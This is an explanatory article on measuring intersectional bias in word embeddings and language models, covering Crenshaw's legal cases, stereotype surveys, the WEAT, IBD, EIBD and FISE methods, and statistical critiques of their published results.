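# Bias against intersectional groups in word embeddings and language models

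## Word vectors, stereotypes and overlapping identities

Language models are programs that learn to predict words from large amounts of text, and they also learn the stereotypes in that text. Most research on this problem has looked at one identity at a time, usually gender or race. Intersectional bias is bias against people who belong to two or more groups at once, such as Black women, Mexican American women or poor white men. It needs separate study because people can hold a stereotype about Black women that they don't hold about Black people or women in general, and tests for racial bias and gender bias may both miss it. Researchers call Black women a subgroup, or intersectional group, whose parent groups are Black people and women.

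### How a stereotype becomes a distance

To do arithmetic on words, programs that process language first turn each one into a vector, a list of often a few hundred numbers called the word's embedding. A program produces these numbers by recording which words appear within a few words of each other in a very large body of text, then adjusting the numbers to reproduce those records as closely as possible. GloVe, an embedding method from Stanford University, multiplies two words' lists number by number and adds up the products. It adjusts the lists until this total, with a correction for how common each word is, comes close to the logarithm of how often the two words occur together. *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) examined GloVe vectors that come from 840 billion words and symbols of web text and cover about 2 million different words.

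Two words can have similar vectors even if they never appear next to each other. "Doctor" and "physician" seldom appear in the same sentence, but their vectors are similar because both often appear near "hospital" and "patient".

The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of products just described, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. In an invented embedding with only two numbers per word, suppose "nurse" is (2, 1), "she" is (3, 1) and "he" is (1, 3). The cosine of "nurse" and "she" is 7 / (√5 × √10), or 0.99. For "nurse" and "he" it is 5 / (√5 × √10), or 0.71. The difference, 0.28, is the association of "nurse" with women.

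A stereotype in an embedding is only a word lying closer to one group than to another. The gap alone is not enough to tell prejudice from accurate reporting, since most nurses are women and text about nurses will reflect that. Guo and Caliskan cite earlier work in which scores of this kind correlated at 0.90 with facts about the world.

A standard embedding has no entry for "Black women" because the phrase is two words. Guo and Caliskan therefore represented each subgroup with twelve first names, since a name can signal both race and gender. The names included Aisha, Keisha and Latoya for Black women and Andrew, Brad and Geoffrey for white men. Names like these are the group words of a test. The attribute words are the words whose closeness to the names is measured, such as "intelligent" or "loud". Researchers divide the average gap between two groups by the spread of the scores to get an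 effect size, which allows comparison between tests.

GloVe produces static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, so "seal" has the same vector whether the text is about an animal or an envelope. Language models compute contextual representations, so the vector for "seal" depends on the rest of the sentence, and the word has as many vectors as there are sentences containing it. A bias measurement can therefore vary with the sentences used. Guo and Caliskan give the example of a small test with twenty words, each occurring in only two sentences. There are 2^20 ways to choose one vector per word, and so 1,048,576 possible effect sizes. The choice of sentence can matter a great deal. When they gave Google's language model BERT a sentence about what men or women excel in and left the last word blank, BERT filled in "science" for men and "sports" for women. When the sentence was about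 what a man or a woman is known for, BERT gave "wit" for both.

Researchers distinguish representational harm, in which a system demeans a group or leaves it out, from allocative harm, in which a system gives a group less of something important, such as interviews, loans or school places. If an embedding places the names of Black women close to "unintelligent", it demeans them, which is a representational harm even if no one builds on the embedding. Allocative harm would occur if a résumé-screening program relied on those vectors and therefore turned down more Black women. Guo and Caliskan warn of this use, but measuring bias in vectors does not show that such harm occurs.

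### What the courts could not see

The legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) introduced the idea that a group can suffer a wrong that does not show up when either of its parent groups is considered alone. The idea comes from American law, and *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* presents it through three employment cases in which Black women were the plaintiffs.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women challenged the company's rule of laying off the newest workers first. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a later round of layoffs. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had employed women, all of them white, for years before 1964. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended merging it with another race suit against the same employer. The plaintiffs objected that their claim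 was not purely about race, but the court refused to let them combine race and sex, saying this would create a "super-remedy" that the law's drafters never intended.

The court in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* made the opposite mistake. Moore had figures showing a large gap between men and women in supervisory jobs, and a smaller one between white and Black men. The court refused to let her represent all the women at the company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman and not simply as a woman. That left her with statistics on Black women alone, of whom there were very few. From 1976 to 1979, Black women held none of the jobs in the top five labor grades. Yet the court found no proof of unequal impact in the supervisory jobs, partly because promoting just two Black women would have brought their share up to the expected level. Researchers who measure bias against subgroups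 have the same problem, because each further division of the data leaves fewer cases to count.

In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women sued over race discrimination on behalf of all Black workers at a pharmaceutical plant. The court let them represent only Black women. It later found extensive racial discrimination at the plant, but awarded back pay to the Black women and nothing to the Black men.

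Crenshaw admits that these complaints look inconsistent when taken together. Black women lost in *DeGraffenreid* because the court thought them no different from white women, and in *Moore* because the court thought them too different. Crenshaw answers that discrimination can reach Black women in more than one way, and compares it to traffic at a crossing, where an accident may be caused by a car from any direction or by several cars at once. Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women, and sometimes the same discrimination as Black men. Often they face the combined effect of both. Sometimes they also face discrimination specifically as Black women, which is not the sum of the other two.

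Crenshaw's essay is about legal claims, but it also touches on stereotypes. Feminist writers of the time often said that society sees men as powerful and women as passive. Crenshaw objected that society does not see Black men as powerful or Black women as passive. Psychologists could test this claim because it is about what people believe.

### The survey behind the word lists

In 2013 the psychologists Ghavami and Peplau published *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, a survey of stereotypes about ten subgroups defined by both gender and ethnicity. According to a textbook chapter, W. W. Norton's *2.2 Sexism and Stereotypes*, American undergraduates wrote down attributes of a group in their own words. The groups were men, women, five ethnic groups (Asian Americans, Black Americans, Latinos, Middle Eastern Americans and white Americans) and the ten subgroups, such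 as Black men or Latina women. The researchers then compared the attributes that came up most often for each group.

They tested three hypotheses:

- The stereotype of a subgroup contains attributes that are missing from the stereotypes of both its parents.
- The stereotype of an ethnic group resembles that of its men more than that of its women.
- The stereotypes of "men" and "women" resemble those of white men and white women more than those of other men and women.

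The answers supported all three. Participants described Middle Eastern women as quiet, family-oriented housewives, but used none of these attributes for Middle Eastern people in general or for Middle Eastern men. *Intersecting race and gender stereotypes* (Phills, Williams and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest figures on how closely the stereotypes of an ethnic group match those of its men. The lists of the fifteen most frequent attributes for "Black" and for Black men had twelve in common, while those for "Black" and for Black women had only five. The attributes given for women of unspecified ethnicity fitted white women best. Participants described Black women as loud, assertive and having an attitude, and gave them few attributes in common with white women, much as one would expect from Crenshaw's remark.

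One explanation is that when a label leaves out race or gender, people assume the most familiar case, so "a Black person" brings a man to mind and "a woman" brings a white woman to mind. But Phills and colleagues review experiments in which people linked "Asian" with women rather than men. The survey loosely fits this. Among the five attributes per group that W. W. Norton prints, Asian Americans in general share three with Asian American men and three with Asian American women. Religious groups also differ. *The gendered nature of Muslim and Christian stereotypes in the United States* (Erentzen, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2022) found that about 80% of the traits people ascribed to Muslims were also ascribed to Muslim men, while the stereotype of Christians drew on men and women about equally. If the people who write web pages make the same assumptions, a test of what an embedding associates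 with "Black" will mostly measure what it associates with Black men.

### Additive, dominated and emergent stereotypes

A subgroup's stereotype can relate to the stereotypes of its parent groups in three ways. It is additive if it draws on both, dominated if nearly all of it comes from one, and emergent to the extent that it contains things found in neither. Guo and Caliskan reprint twelve to fifteen of the survey's words for each of the larger groups they studied, and these counts come from comparing the lists word by word. They use "Mexican American" for the group that W. W. Norton calls Latine.

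| Subgroup | Words on its list | Also on the ethnic list only | Also on the gender list only | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 14 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| White men | 15 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Black men | 13 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mexican American women | 13 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Black women | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The stereotype of white women is additive. "Rich" and "blond" come from the list for white people, "emotional" and "submissive" come from the list for women, and only "ditsy" is new. Race dominates the stereotype of Black men. Nine of its thirteen words are on the list for Black people, including "tall", the only one also on the list for men. The stereotype of Black women is emergent. None of its words are on the list for women, and ten, including "confident", "overweight" and "unfeminine", are not on the list for Black people either. Guo and Caliskan count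 nine of these ten as emergent. They leave out "unintelligent", presumably because the list for Black people already has "uneducated".

Most real stereotypes are mixtures, as the row for Mexican American women shows, and which pattern prevails depends on the identities involved. *Intersectional stereotypes* (Gans, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2026) examined combinations of race and old age. In 2019, the researchers asked American adults to list words that most people associate with various groups of women, and they kept the answers of 426 participants. Stereotypes of old white women shared 69% of their content with those of old women and 41% with those of white women, so age dominated. Race weighed more for old Arab women, whose stereotypes shared 63% of their content with those of Arab women and 55% with those of old women. For old Black women, the two were nearly level. Gans and colleagues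 conclude that the rarer, more noticeable identity tends to dominate, and that the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for emergence. They inferred how noticeable each identity is from its share of the population rather than asking participants. Some emergent traits did appear. Thirteen people listed "discriminated against" for old Arab women, while nobody listed it for Arab women or for old women.

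The same answers contain a variant of the additive pattern, in which the combined group's stereotypes average the stereotypes of its two parent groups. Participants listed "loud" 44 times for Black women, once for old women and 22 times for old Black women.

Results also depend on how stereotypes are measured. In *On intersectionality*, an experiment from 2022, participants rated social roles on scales instead of listing words. The ratings for white men, Black men and white women were consistent with adding the effect of race to the effect of gender. The ratings for Black women were not, but they showed no distinctive stereotype either, since they did not differ from the ratings for people whose race and gender were not mentioned. In both designs, the results for Black women differed from the sum of the two effects, but only the word lists showed attributes specific to them.

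Whether an attribute counts as emergent also depends on the cutoff for the lists. In Guo and Caliskan's lists, "dark-skinned" counts as emergent for Black women and for Black men because it is missing from the list for Black people. The students probably did associate dark skin with Black people, but found it too obvious to write down or wrote it down too rarely for it to make the list. Such omissions also affect Guo and Caliskan's test of whether a program could find emergent stereotypes in an embedding, because they used these lists as the answer key.

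## Finding the words that static embeddings tie to a subgroup

To check whether an embedding contains the stereotypes on the survey's lists, researchers need a score for how close a word is to a group's names and a rule for which scores are high enough to count. Guo and Caliskan took their score from an earlier test for racial and gender bias and added a rule for subgroups.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

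*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) modelled the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test. Psychologists measure how quickly people pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and then time the opposite pairing. They treat the faster pairing as the stronger association. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of response time.

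The test needs four sets of words. X and Y are the things to compare, such as the names of white people and the names of Black people. A and B are opposing attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each word w in X or Y gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic is the sum of these scores over X minus their sum over Y. In an invented example from *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023), A holds two stereotypes of men and B two stereotypes of women. "He" has cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with the first pair and 0.2 and 0.1 with the second, so its score is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. "Man" scores 0.3, "she" −0.3 and "woman" −0.6. The test statistic is therefore 0.8 − (−0.9) = 1.7.

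A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a difference. The researcher pools the words of X and Y and splits them in half in every possible way. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger test statistic than the real one. Four words allow only six splits, and none gives a statistic above 1.7. Eight words on each side allow 12,870 splits, and thirty-two on each side allow about 1.8 × 10^18, which is too many to check. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019), Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 splits at random, fitted a normal curve to the results and read the p-value off the curve's tail. Their smallest p-values, around 10^-8, are extrapolations, because 100,000 splits can't directly show a share below 1 in 100,000.

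The formula for the effect size is:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

In the example this is 0.85 / 0.44, or about 1.9. The highest possible value is 2, which occurs when all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share another.

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on GloVe vectors, and all ten came out in the expected direction. Eight of them repeated published experiments on people. These are five of the eight:

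| Comparison | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| White and Black names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's and women's names | Career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts | Male and female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts | Male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |

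The two columns of numbers are on different scales because the experiments sample people, while WEAT samples words. The 1.81 therefore does not mean that GloVe has a stronger gender bias than the 39,000 people who took the career and family test.

The other two tests used names from a field experiment on hiring, in which researchers answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the candidate's name. Candidates with white names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. In GloVe, the same white names lay closer to pleasant words than the Black names did, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The results don't depend on GloVe either. In a 2016 draft, Caliskan and colleagues reported large and significant effects each time when they repeated every test with word2vec, another embedding method, on Google News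 text.

WEAT scores are relative, so an effect size of 1.41 could arise because white names lie close to pleasant words, because Black names lie close to unpleasant ones, or both.

The tests also reveal little about subgroups. The lists of Black and white names mix men and women, so the tests would average a stereotype specific to Black women with the embedding's associations for Black men. The career test used the women's names Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann and Donna. None is among the twelve names that Guo and Caliskan use for Black women, and Sarah is on their list for white women. A test with these names probably measures what the embedding associates with white women.

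### A score for a single word

WEAT compares whole sets of words, but finding a stereotype means judging one word at a time. Caliskan and colleagues had a version for this too, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It takes a word's cosines with the group words of two groups and divides the difference between the two averages by the spread of all the cosines:

score(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together)

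Suppose that each group has two names, and that a word has cosines of 0.30 and 0.34 with the first group's names and 0.10 and 0.14 with the second's. The averages are 0.32 and 0.12, and the difference is 0.20. The four cosines have a mean of 0.22 and lie 0.08, 0.12, −0.12 and −0.08 away from it. The average of the squares of these distances is 0.0104, and its square root, 0.102, is the spread. The score is 0.20 / 0.102 = 1.96. (This is the population standard deviation, which divides by four. Dividing by three, as statisticians usually do for a sample, would give a spread of 0.118 and a score of 1.70.)

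A word can get a high score even if it is almost equally close to both groups' names, because the score reflects how cleanly the word separates them. If the cosines were 0.228 and 0.232 for the first group and 0.208 and 0.212 for the second, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.02, but the spread would also shrink tenfold, so the score would still be 1.96.

Caliskan and colleagues used the score to compare embeddings with real-world data. They found the 0.90 correlation that Guo and Caliskan cite between how strongly the names of 50 occupations are associated with women and the percentage of women among American workers in those occupations in 2015. For 50 first names that both sexes use, the correlation between a name's association with women and the percentage of women among people with that name in the 1990 census was 0.84.

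### Detecting intersectional and emergent words

Guo and Caliskan built their first method, Intersectional Bias Detection (IBD), on this score. It compares the names of six subgroups, the men and women of three ethnic groups (Black, white and Mexican American). To find the words tied to Black women, IBD goes through these steps:

1. Score every candidate word on the names of Black women against the names of one other subgroup, such as white men.
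2. Mark the word if its score is above a threshold.
3. Repeat this for each of the other four subgroups.
4. Put every marked word on the list.

In the last step, a word needs to pass only one of the five comparisons, so a word equally close to the names of Black women and Black men can still make the list through the comparison with white men. This suits the purpose of IBD, which is to find the whole stereotype of a subgroup, including the parts it shares with its parent groups.

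Emergent Intersectional Bias Detection (EIBD) is meant to remove from IBD's list the words that the subgroup shares with a parent group. It scores each word again, on women against men and on Black people against other ethnic groups. It drops any word that exceeds the threshold for either parent group and counts the rest as emergent.

That is the rule as Guo and Caliskan describe it in prose. The formula in their appendix is different. If L is IBD's list, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the words tied to a parent group in each comparison, the formula amounts to:

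emergent words = (L − R₁) ∪ (L − R₂) ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means "or", so a word stays if it survives even one of the removals. Suppose L contains "loud" and "overweight", and "loud" exceeds the threshold for race but not for gender. The race comparison removes "loud", but the gender comparison leaves it in, and the union puts it back. The formula also compares each parent group with itself. Such a comparison always gives a score of zero, so it removes nothing, and the union then restores the whole of L. Read literally, the formula makes EIBD return the same list as IBD. This is probably a slip in notation. The rule in the prose would be:

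emergent words = L − (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

Even the corrected rule can drop emergent words if the names for a parent group are simply the names of its subgroups combined, as seems likely. Half of the names for Black people would then belong to Black women. A word with a cosine of 0.30 with every Black woman's name and 0.10 with every other name is as purely emergent as a word can be. It would still score 1.15 for Black people against white people, and EIBD would drop it at any threshold below that.

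### What the accuracy figures mean

Guo and Caliskan tested both methods on 98 attribute words. Of these, 73 came from the survey's lists for the various groups, and the other 25 were insect names, such as "gnat" and "weevil", which should have no connection with any group. A method was right if it flagged a word on the survey's list for the subgroup or did not flag a word missing from that list. Accuracy is the share of the 98 words that the method got right.

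Guo and Caliskan compare their accuracies with what they call the random chance of correct identification, which is 14.3% for IBD on Black women. That figure is the share of the 98 words that are on the list, 14 out of 98. Only a program that answered "yes" to every word would have an accuracy that low. The more telling comparison is with a program that always answers "no":

| Method and subgroup | Words to find | Words judged correctly | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
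|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD, Black women | 14 | 80 | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| EIBD, Black women | 9 | 83 | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| IBD, Mexican American women | 13 | 81 | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| EIBD, Mexican American women | 6 | 64 | 65.3% | 93.9% |

A program that answered "no" for every word would have made fewer errors than either method on both subgroups. Its only errors would be the stereotype words it missed, one for each word on the list. A method that makes more errors than that must have flagged more wrong words than right ones, so more than half of the words flagged in each task were wrong. For the emergent stereotype of Mexican American women, EIBD made 34 errors. Even if it found all six stereotype words, it also flagged 34 others, so at most 15% of its flagged words were right.

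These counts also conflict with the appendix, where EIBD uses the same threshold as IBD. EIBD made 34 errors for Mexican American women and had only six emergent words to miss, so at least 28 of the errors were false alarms. With the same threshold, EIBD could flag only words that IBD also flagged. Those included at most 17 words that were not on the survey's list, since IBD made 17 errors, and at most seven that were on the list but not emergent. EIBD could therefore have raised at most 24 false alarms. Guo and Caliskan must have used a different threshold for the emergent task.

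For each task, Guo and Caliskan chose the threshold with the largest gap between the true positive rate (the share of listed words that the method flags) and the false positive rate (the share of all other words that it flags), rather than the one with the highest accuracy. For IBD on Black women, flagging one more listed word raises the first rate by 1/14, while one more false alarm raises the second by only 1/84. A threshold that gains one listed word is therefore preferred even if it adds up to five false alarms, although this lowers accuracy. That is reasonable if the aim is a shortlist for people to check, but it makes accuracy a poor summary of the result. Guo and Caliskan also chose the thresholds on the same 98 words that they used for the test, so the methods would probably do worse on new words.

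The ROC curves in the paper are better evidence than the accuracies. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on how few words are on the list or which threshold the researchers picked. Random scores would tend to follow the diagonal, and a curve well above it means that the method tends to rank the listed words above the others. A method can do this and still have a low accuracy. For instance, if IBD found ten of the fourteen words for Black women, its accuracy implies that it flagged 24 words in all. About 42% of those would be right, three times the share of listed words in the full set. But with only six to fourteen words to find, each one moves the curve a long way, and even random scores will usually produce a curve whose best point is somewhat above the diagonal.

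It is also unclear which words the methods found. In their discussion, Guo and Caliskan list nine emergent words for Black women, including "aggressive", "assertive" and "promiscuous", and six for Mexican American women, namely "cook", "curvy", "feisty", "maids", "promiscuous" and "sexy". These are exactly the words in the answer key, and a method that flagged only them would have been 100% accurate. The lists therefore show what the survey's participants believed, and only the accuracies are evidence of what GloVe contains.

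### Statistical objections

Critics have raised three main objections to WEAT, about the choice of words, word frequency and averaging. The first two also apply to IBD because it uses nearly the same score.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that the choice of gender words can reverse a WEAT result. With "masculine" and "feminine", WEAT rated "door" as more male than "curtain". With "man" and "woman", it rated "door" as more female. The effect size was 2, the maximum, both times, and the p-value was 0. They also proved that when every set contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the underlying differences are.

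This is a fair warning about the effect size, but the p-values in the example are less damaging than they look. Two words allow only two splits, and WEAT counts only splits that score higher than the real one, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. If the real split counted too, as in many permutation tests, "door" and "curtain" would have a p-value of 0.5 both times. Caliskan and colleagues had at least six words in every set, and most of their lists came from psychologists who had chosen them for other experiments. IBD avoids the extreme case because it has twelve names for each subgroup, but twelve other names might still give different words.

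The objection about frequency is harder to answer. In GloVe and similar embeddings, common words tend to have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose "door" has a dot product of 6 with each of two gender words, so by this measure it is neutral. If the vector for "door" has length 4 and the gender words have lengths 5 and 3, the cosines are 6 / (4 × 5) = 0.30 and 6 / (4 × 3) = 0.50. "Door" looks biased only because one gender word is more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a neutral word has equal cosines with two words only if they are equally frequent. They point out that "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally frequent in most texts, but the words in other lists may not be.

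In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) tested whether word frequency alone can produce apparent gender bias. They randomly shuffled the words of English Wikipedia five times and trained embeddings on the results. Every word kept its frequency but lost its usual neighbours, so no stereotype could remain. Cosine scores still showed a bias towards men in common words, and the bias grew with frequency. This is probably because male words are more common than female ones. In the original text, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times.

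Word frequency can also distort measurements of racial bias. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, trained embeddings on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and ran WEAT on each. The areas' anti-Black scores had a correlation of 0.23 with their residents' implicit bias. When the researchers controlled for how rare Black names were in each area's tweets, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Their explanation is that embeddings place rare words near other rare words, and negative words are rarer than positive ones. Black names therefore get more negative scores where people seldom write them, which is mostly where few Black people live.

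That result concerns differences between regions, and it doesn't show how much of the original effect size of 1.41 is due to frequency. But Caliskan and colleagues had to leave out some Black names because they were too rare in the GloVe text, so the Black names they kept may well have been rarer than the white ones too. The risk is greater for IBD, because names such as Lakisha and Nichelle are probably much rarer in web text than Andrew and Peter, and some of the attribute words, such as "bigbutt" and "darkskinned", are probably rare too. These words could score high for Black women partly because the names and the words are both rare. Insect words such as "weevil" and "blackfly" could serve as a check, since they are also rare but no stereotype links them to Black women. Guo and Caliskan do not report how many insect words their methods flagged.

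Some measures reduce the problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose measuring how far a word's vector extends along the direction from one gender word to another, without dividing by the length of the word's vector. They used this measure to compare word2vec vectors with the text behind them. On average, neutral words were no more gendered in the vectors than in the text, while stereotyped words such as "nurse" were more so. Valentini and colleagues prefer to count how much more often a word appears near female words than near male ones, without using vectors. This count showed no clear dependence on frequency in the shuffled text, apart from a slight male bias at all frequencies. But it misses indirect similarity, such as that between "doctor" and "physician". Neither measure immediately replaced WEAT. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) acknowledged WEAT's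 sensitivity to frequency but used it because it was the most common test. The paper also noted that the direction-based measure still needed to be extended to more types of bias and more languages.

The third objection is that WEAT averages each word's cosines with a list of attributes and then treats the averages as raw data, which hides how much the individual cosines vary. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak simulated data with no bias and found that such procedures could easily give results similar to the published ones. They recommend a model that keeps every cosine and estimates a range of plausible values for each word. When they applied it to religion, gender and race, the ranges were fairly wide, and stereotyped attributes differed only modestly from other words about people. They also criticise many studies for lacking neutral words for comparison, which the insects do provide.

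These objections weaken the p-values and effect sizes more than they weaken the general finding that embeddings contain social associations. Averaging could not produce a correlation of 0.90 with employment statistics, because those statistics come from outside the embedding. The only outside check on the individual words that IBD and EIBD flag is the survey, where false alarms outnumber hits.

### Searching without a word list

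IBD and EIBD can only choose among the words they are given. Guo and Caliskan suggest applying their thresholds to the whole vocabulary of GloVe, but they note that people would then have to judge the results. For Black women, IBD flagged at least five of the 84 words that were not on the list, or 6%. At that rate, a search through 2 million words would produce about 120,000 false alarms for people to review, although the number might be lower because most words have less to do with people than the test words do.

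*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that starts with a list of names and generates association tests for clusters of them, so nobody has to decide in advance which attributes to look for. Swinger and colleagues applied it to three public embeddings with names from the US Social Security Administration. The tests covered race, gender, religion and age, among other things, and crowd workers' answers largely agreed with the biases the algorithm found.

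Clustering names is attractive for research on subgroups because a cluster may correspond to a combination of identities that no one thought to test. Swinger and colleagues give the example of caste, where an American expert might never check whether an embedding is biased against certain Indian surnames. However, crowd workers who check the results can only confirm stereotypes they already know, so they can't tell a real discovery from a false alarm when they have never heard of a stereotype about a small subgroup.

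## Which traits and occupations embeddings give to each combination of race, gender and class

The first names in Guo and Caliskan's tests indicate little about whether someone is rich or poor, so researchers have to use words such as "wealthy" and "needy" to include class. Researchers who studied one identity at a time had already used ordinary words and surnames, and they checked their results against census data.

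### A century of stereotypes about single groups

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, compared nine embeddings of mostly American books and other texts, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, and a newer one from Google News. They averaged the vectors of words such as "she" and "female" into one vector for women and did the same for men. They measured an occupation's gender bias as the difference between its distances from the two averages. They represented white, Asian and Hispanic people with twenty surnames each.

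In the Google News vectors, this score accounted for 50% of the variation between occupations in the share of women working in them in 2015. The corresponding figures were 28% for Hispanic workers and 6.5% for Asian workers. In the older embeddings, gender scores accounted for at least 12% of the variation in every decade, and a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women throughout. But occupations with equal numbers of men and women were still closer to the male words.

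That lean could be a stereotype, and Garg and colleagues found some evidence that embeddings reflect more than employment figures. They compared the vectors with crowd workers' ratings of how male or female each occupation seems. When the embedding made an occupation more female than its workforce, the crowd workers tended to rate it that way too (a correlation of 0.81). In a 2017 draft of the paper, they used the ratings and the employment figures together to predict the embedding's bias, and only the ratings still mattered.

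The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "passive", "inhibited" and "sensitive" in 1990. After 1960, words for competence slowly became more associated with women, at a rate that would have made them equally associated with women and men soon after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change. Such shifts do not necessarily mean that attitudes changed. According to the literature review in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), later research found that the traits most associated with a group could change a great deal while their average positivity stayed much the same.

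Garg and colleagues had to leave out Black Americans because too many of their surnames are also common among white Americans. Surnames don't indicate gender either, so a method based on surnames can't separate Asian women from Asian men.

### Two axes and four quadrants

Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, did without names altogether. Their procedure, Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction (FISE), needs only words for the parent groups, whereas IBD needs names for every subgroup. It has five steps:

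1. Choose the words to classify, such as occupations, and make a list of group words for each of six groups: rich people, poor people, white people, Black people, men and women.
2. Calculate each word's average cosine similarity with each list.
3. Subtract the averages in pairs: rich minus poor, white minus Black, men minus women.
4. Use two of these differences as coordinates, so that every word lands in one of four quadrants, such as rich men or poor women.
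5. Count the words in each quadrant and compare their qualities, such as how positive they are.

Suppose "intellectual" has an average cosine of 0.40 with words for rich people, 0.25 with words for poor people, 0.35 with words for men and 0.25 with words for women. Subtracting gives coordinates of 0.15 for class and 0.10 for gender, the values in Charlesworth and colleagues' illustration. Both are positive, so the word counts as a trait of rich men. A word with coordinates of 0.001 and 0.001 would count just as much, because only the signs determine the quadrant.

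### Occupations checked against labour data

To test the procedure, Charlesworth and colleagues classified 143 occupations twice, first with the GloVe vectors that Guo and Caliskan used and then with American labour statistics for 2022.

| Combination | Share of occupations in labour data | Share of occupations in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 48% | 59% |
| White women | 37% | 20% |
| Black men | 10% | 12% |
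| Black women | 5% | 9% |

An occupation counted as white only if its share of white workers exceeded its share of Black workers by more than 50 percentage points. A job with 70% white and 25% Black workers would therefore count as Black, so the 5% for Black women does not refer to jobs that mostly Black women do.

Charlesworth and colleagues report that the two columns do not differ significantly (P = 0.06), using a chi-squared test, which measures how far apart two sets of counts are. But the test gives their value of 7.53 when the percentages are entered as counts, as if there were 100 occupations. With all 143, the value would be about 10.8 and P about 0.01. The columns do differ, mainly because white women's share in GloVe is little more than half their share in the labour data. Rich women's share also falls by about half, from 21% to 10%.

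Similar totals can hide many errors about individual occupations, so Charlesworth and colleagues also counted how often the two classifications agreed. They describe the results as no better than chance without defining chance. Their test values fit a comparison with 50%, the success rate of a coin toss. That is an odd standard for a choice between four quadrants, where picking at random would be right 25% of the time. A fairer version of chance keeps GloVe's totals for each quadrant but shuffles the occupations among them. Another useful comparison is with a program that always names the largest quadrant in the labour data. Both can be worked out from the published percentages:

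| Identities | Agreement, all occupations | Shuffled occupations | Always the largest quadrant | Agreement, clear cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 57% | 37% | 48% | 69% |
| Gender and class | 47% | 27% | 33% | 70% |
| Race and class | 51% | 37% | 53% | 70% |

By this standard, FISE did better than Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge, since it beat shuffling by 14 to 20 points. For race and class, however, always answering "white and rich" would have been right slightly more often than FISE was.

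The last column leaves out ambiguous occupations. GloVe placed "judge", "accountant" and "bartender" with white men, while the labour data placed them with white women, although women held only 55% to 59% of such jobs. Charlesworth and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with stricter cutoffs, such as under 30% women for a male occupation and over 70% for a female one. Agreement rose to about 70%. The stricter test is reasonable in that an embedding can be expected to do less well on occupations that are evenly split. However, judging by the reported figures, only 42, 33 and 27 occupations were left in the three comparisons, and the ranges of uncertainty run from about 50% to about 85%. Charlesworth and colleagues also seem to have chosen the cutoffs after looking at the errors. They don't report how many of the remaining occupations fall in each quadrant, so it is unclear how often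 giving the same answer for every occupation would be correct.

### Traits, and how far they depend on the embedding

No statistics exist on which groups are really more honest or cruel, so the trait associations can't be checked against real differences between groups. Charlesworth and colleagues took the 50 most positive and the 50 most negative words from a list of about 400 traits. The main GloVe embedding associated 59% of these words with white men and 5% with Black women.

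The 59% means that 59 of the 100 traits lie closer to the words for men than to those for women, and closer to the words for white people than to those for Black people. FISE counts each trait once, however often people use it and whoever they use it about, so it doesn't measure how often people discuss each group. Kellogg Insight's *The Stereotypes Lurking in Our Language* (2024) presents the figure as if it did.

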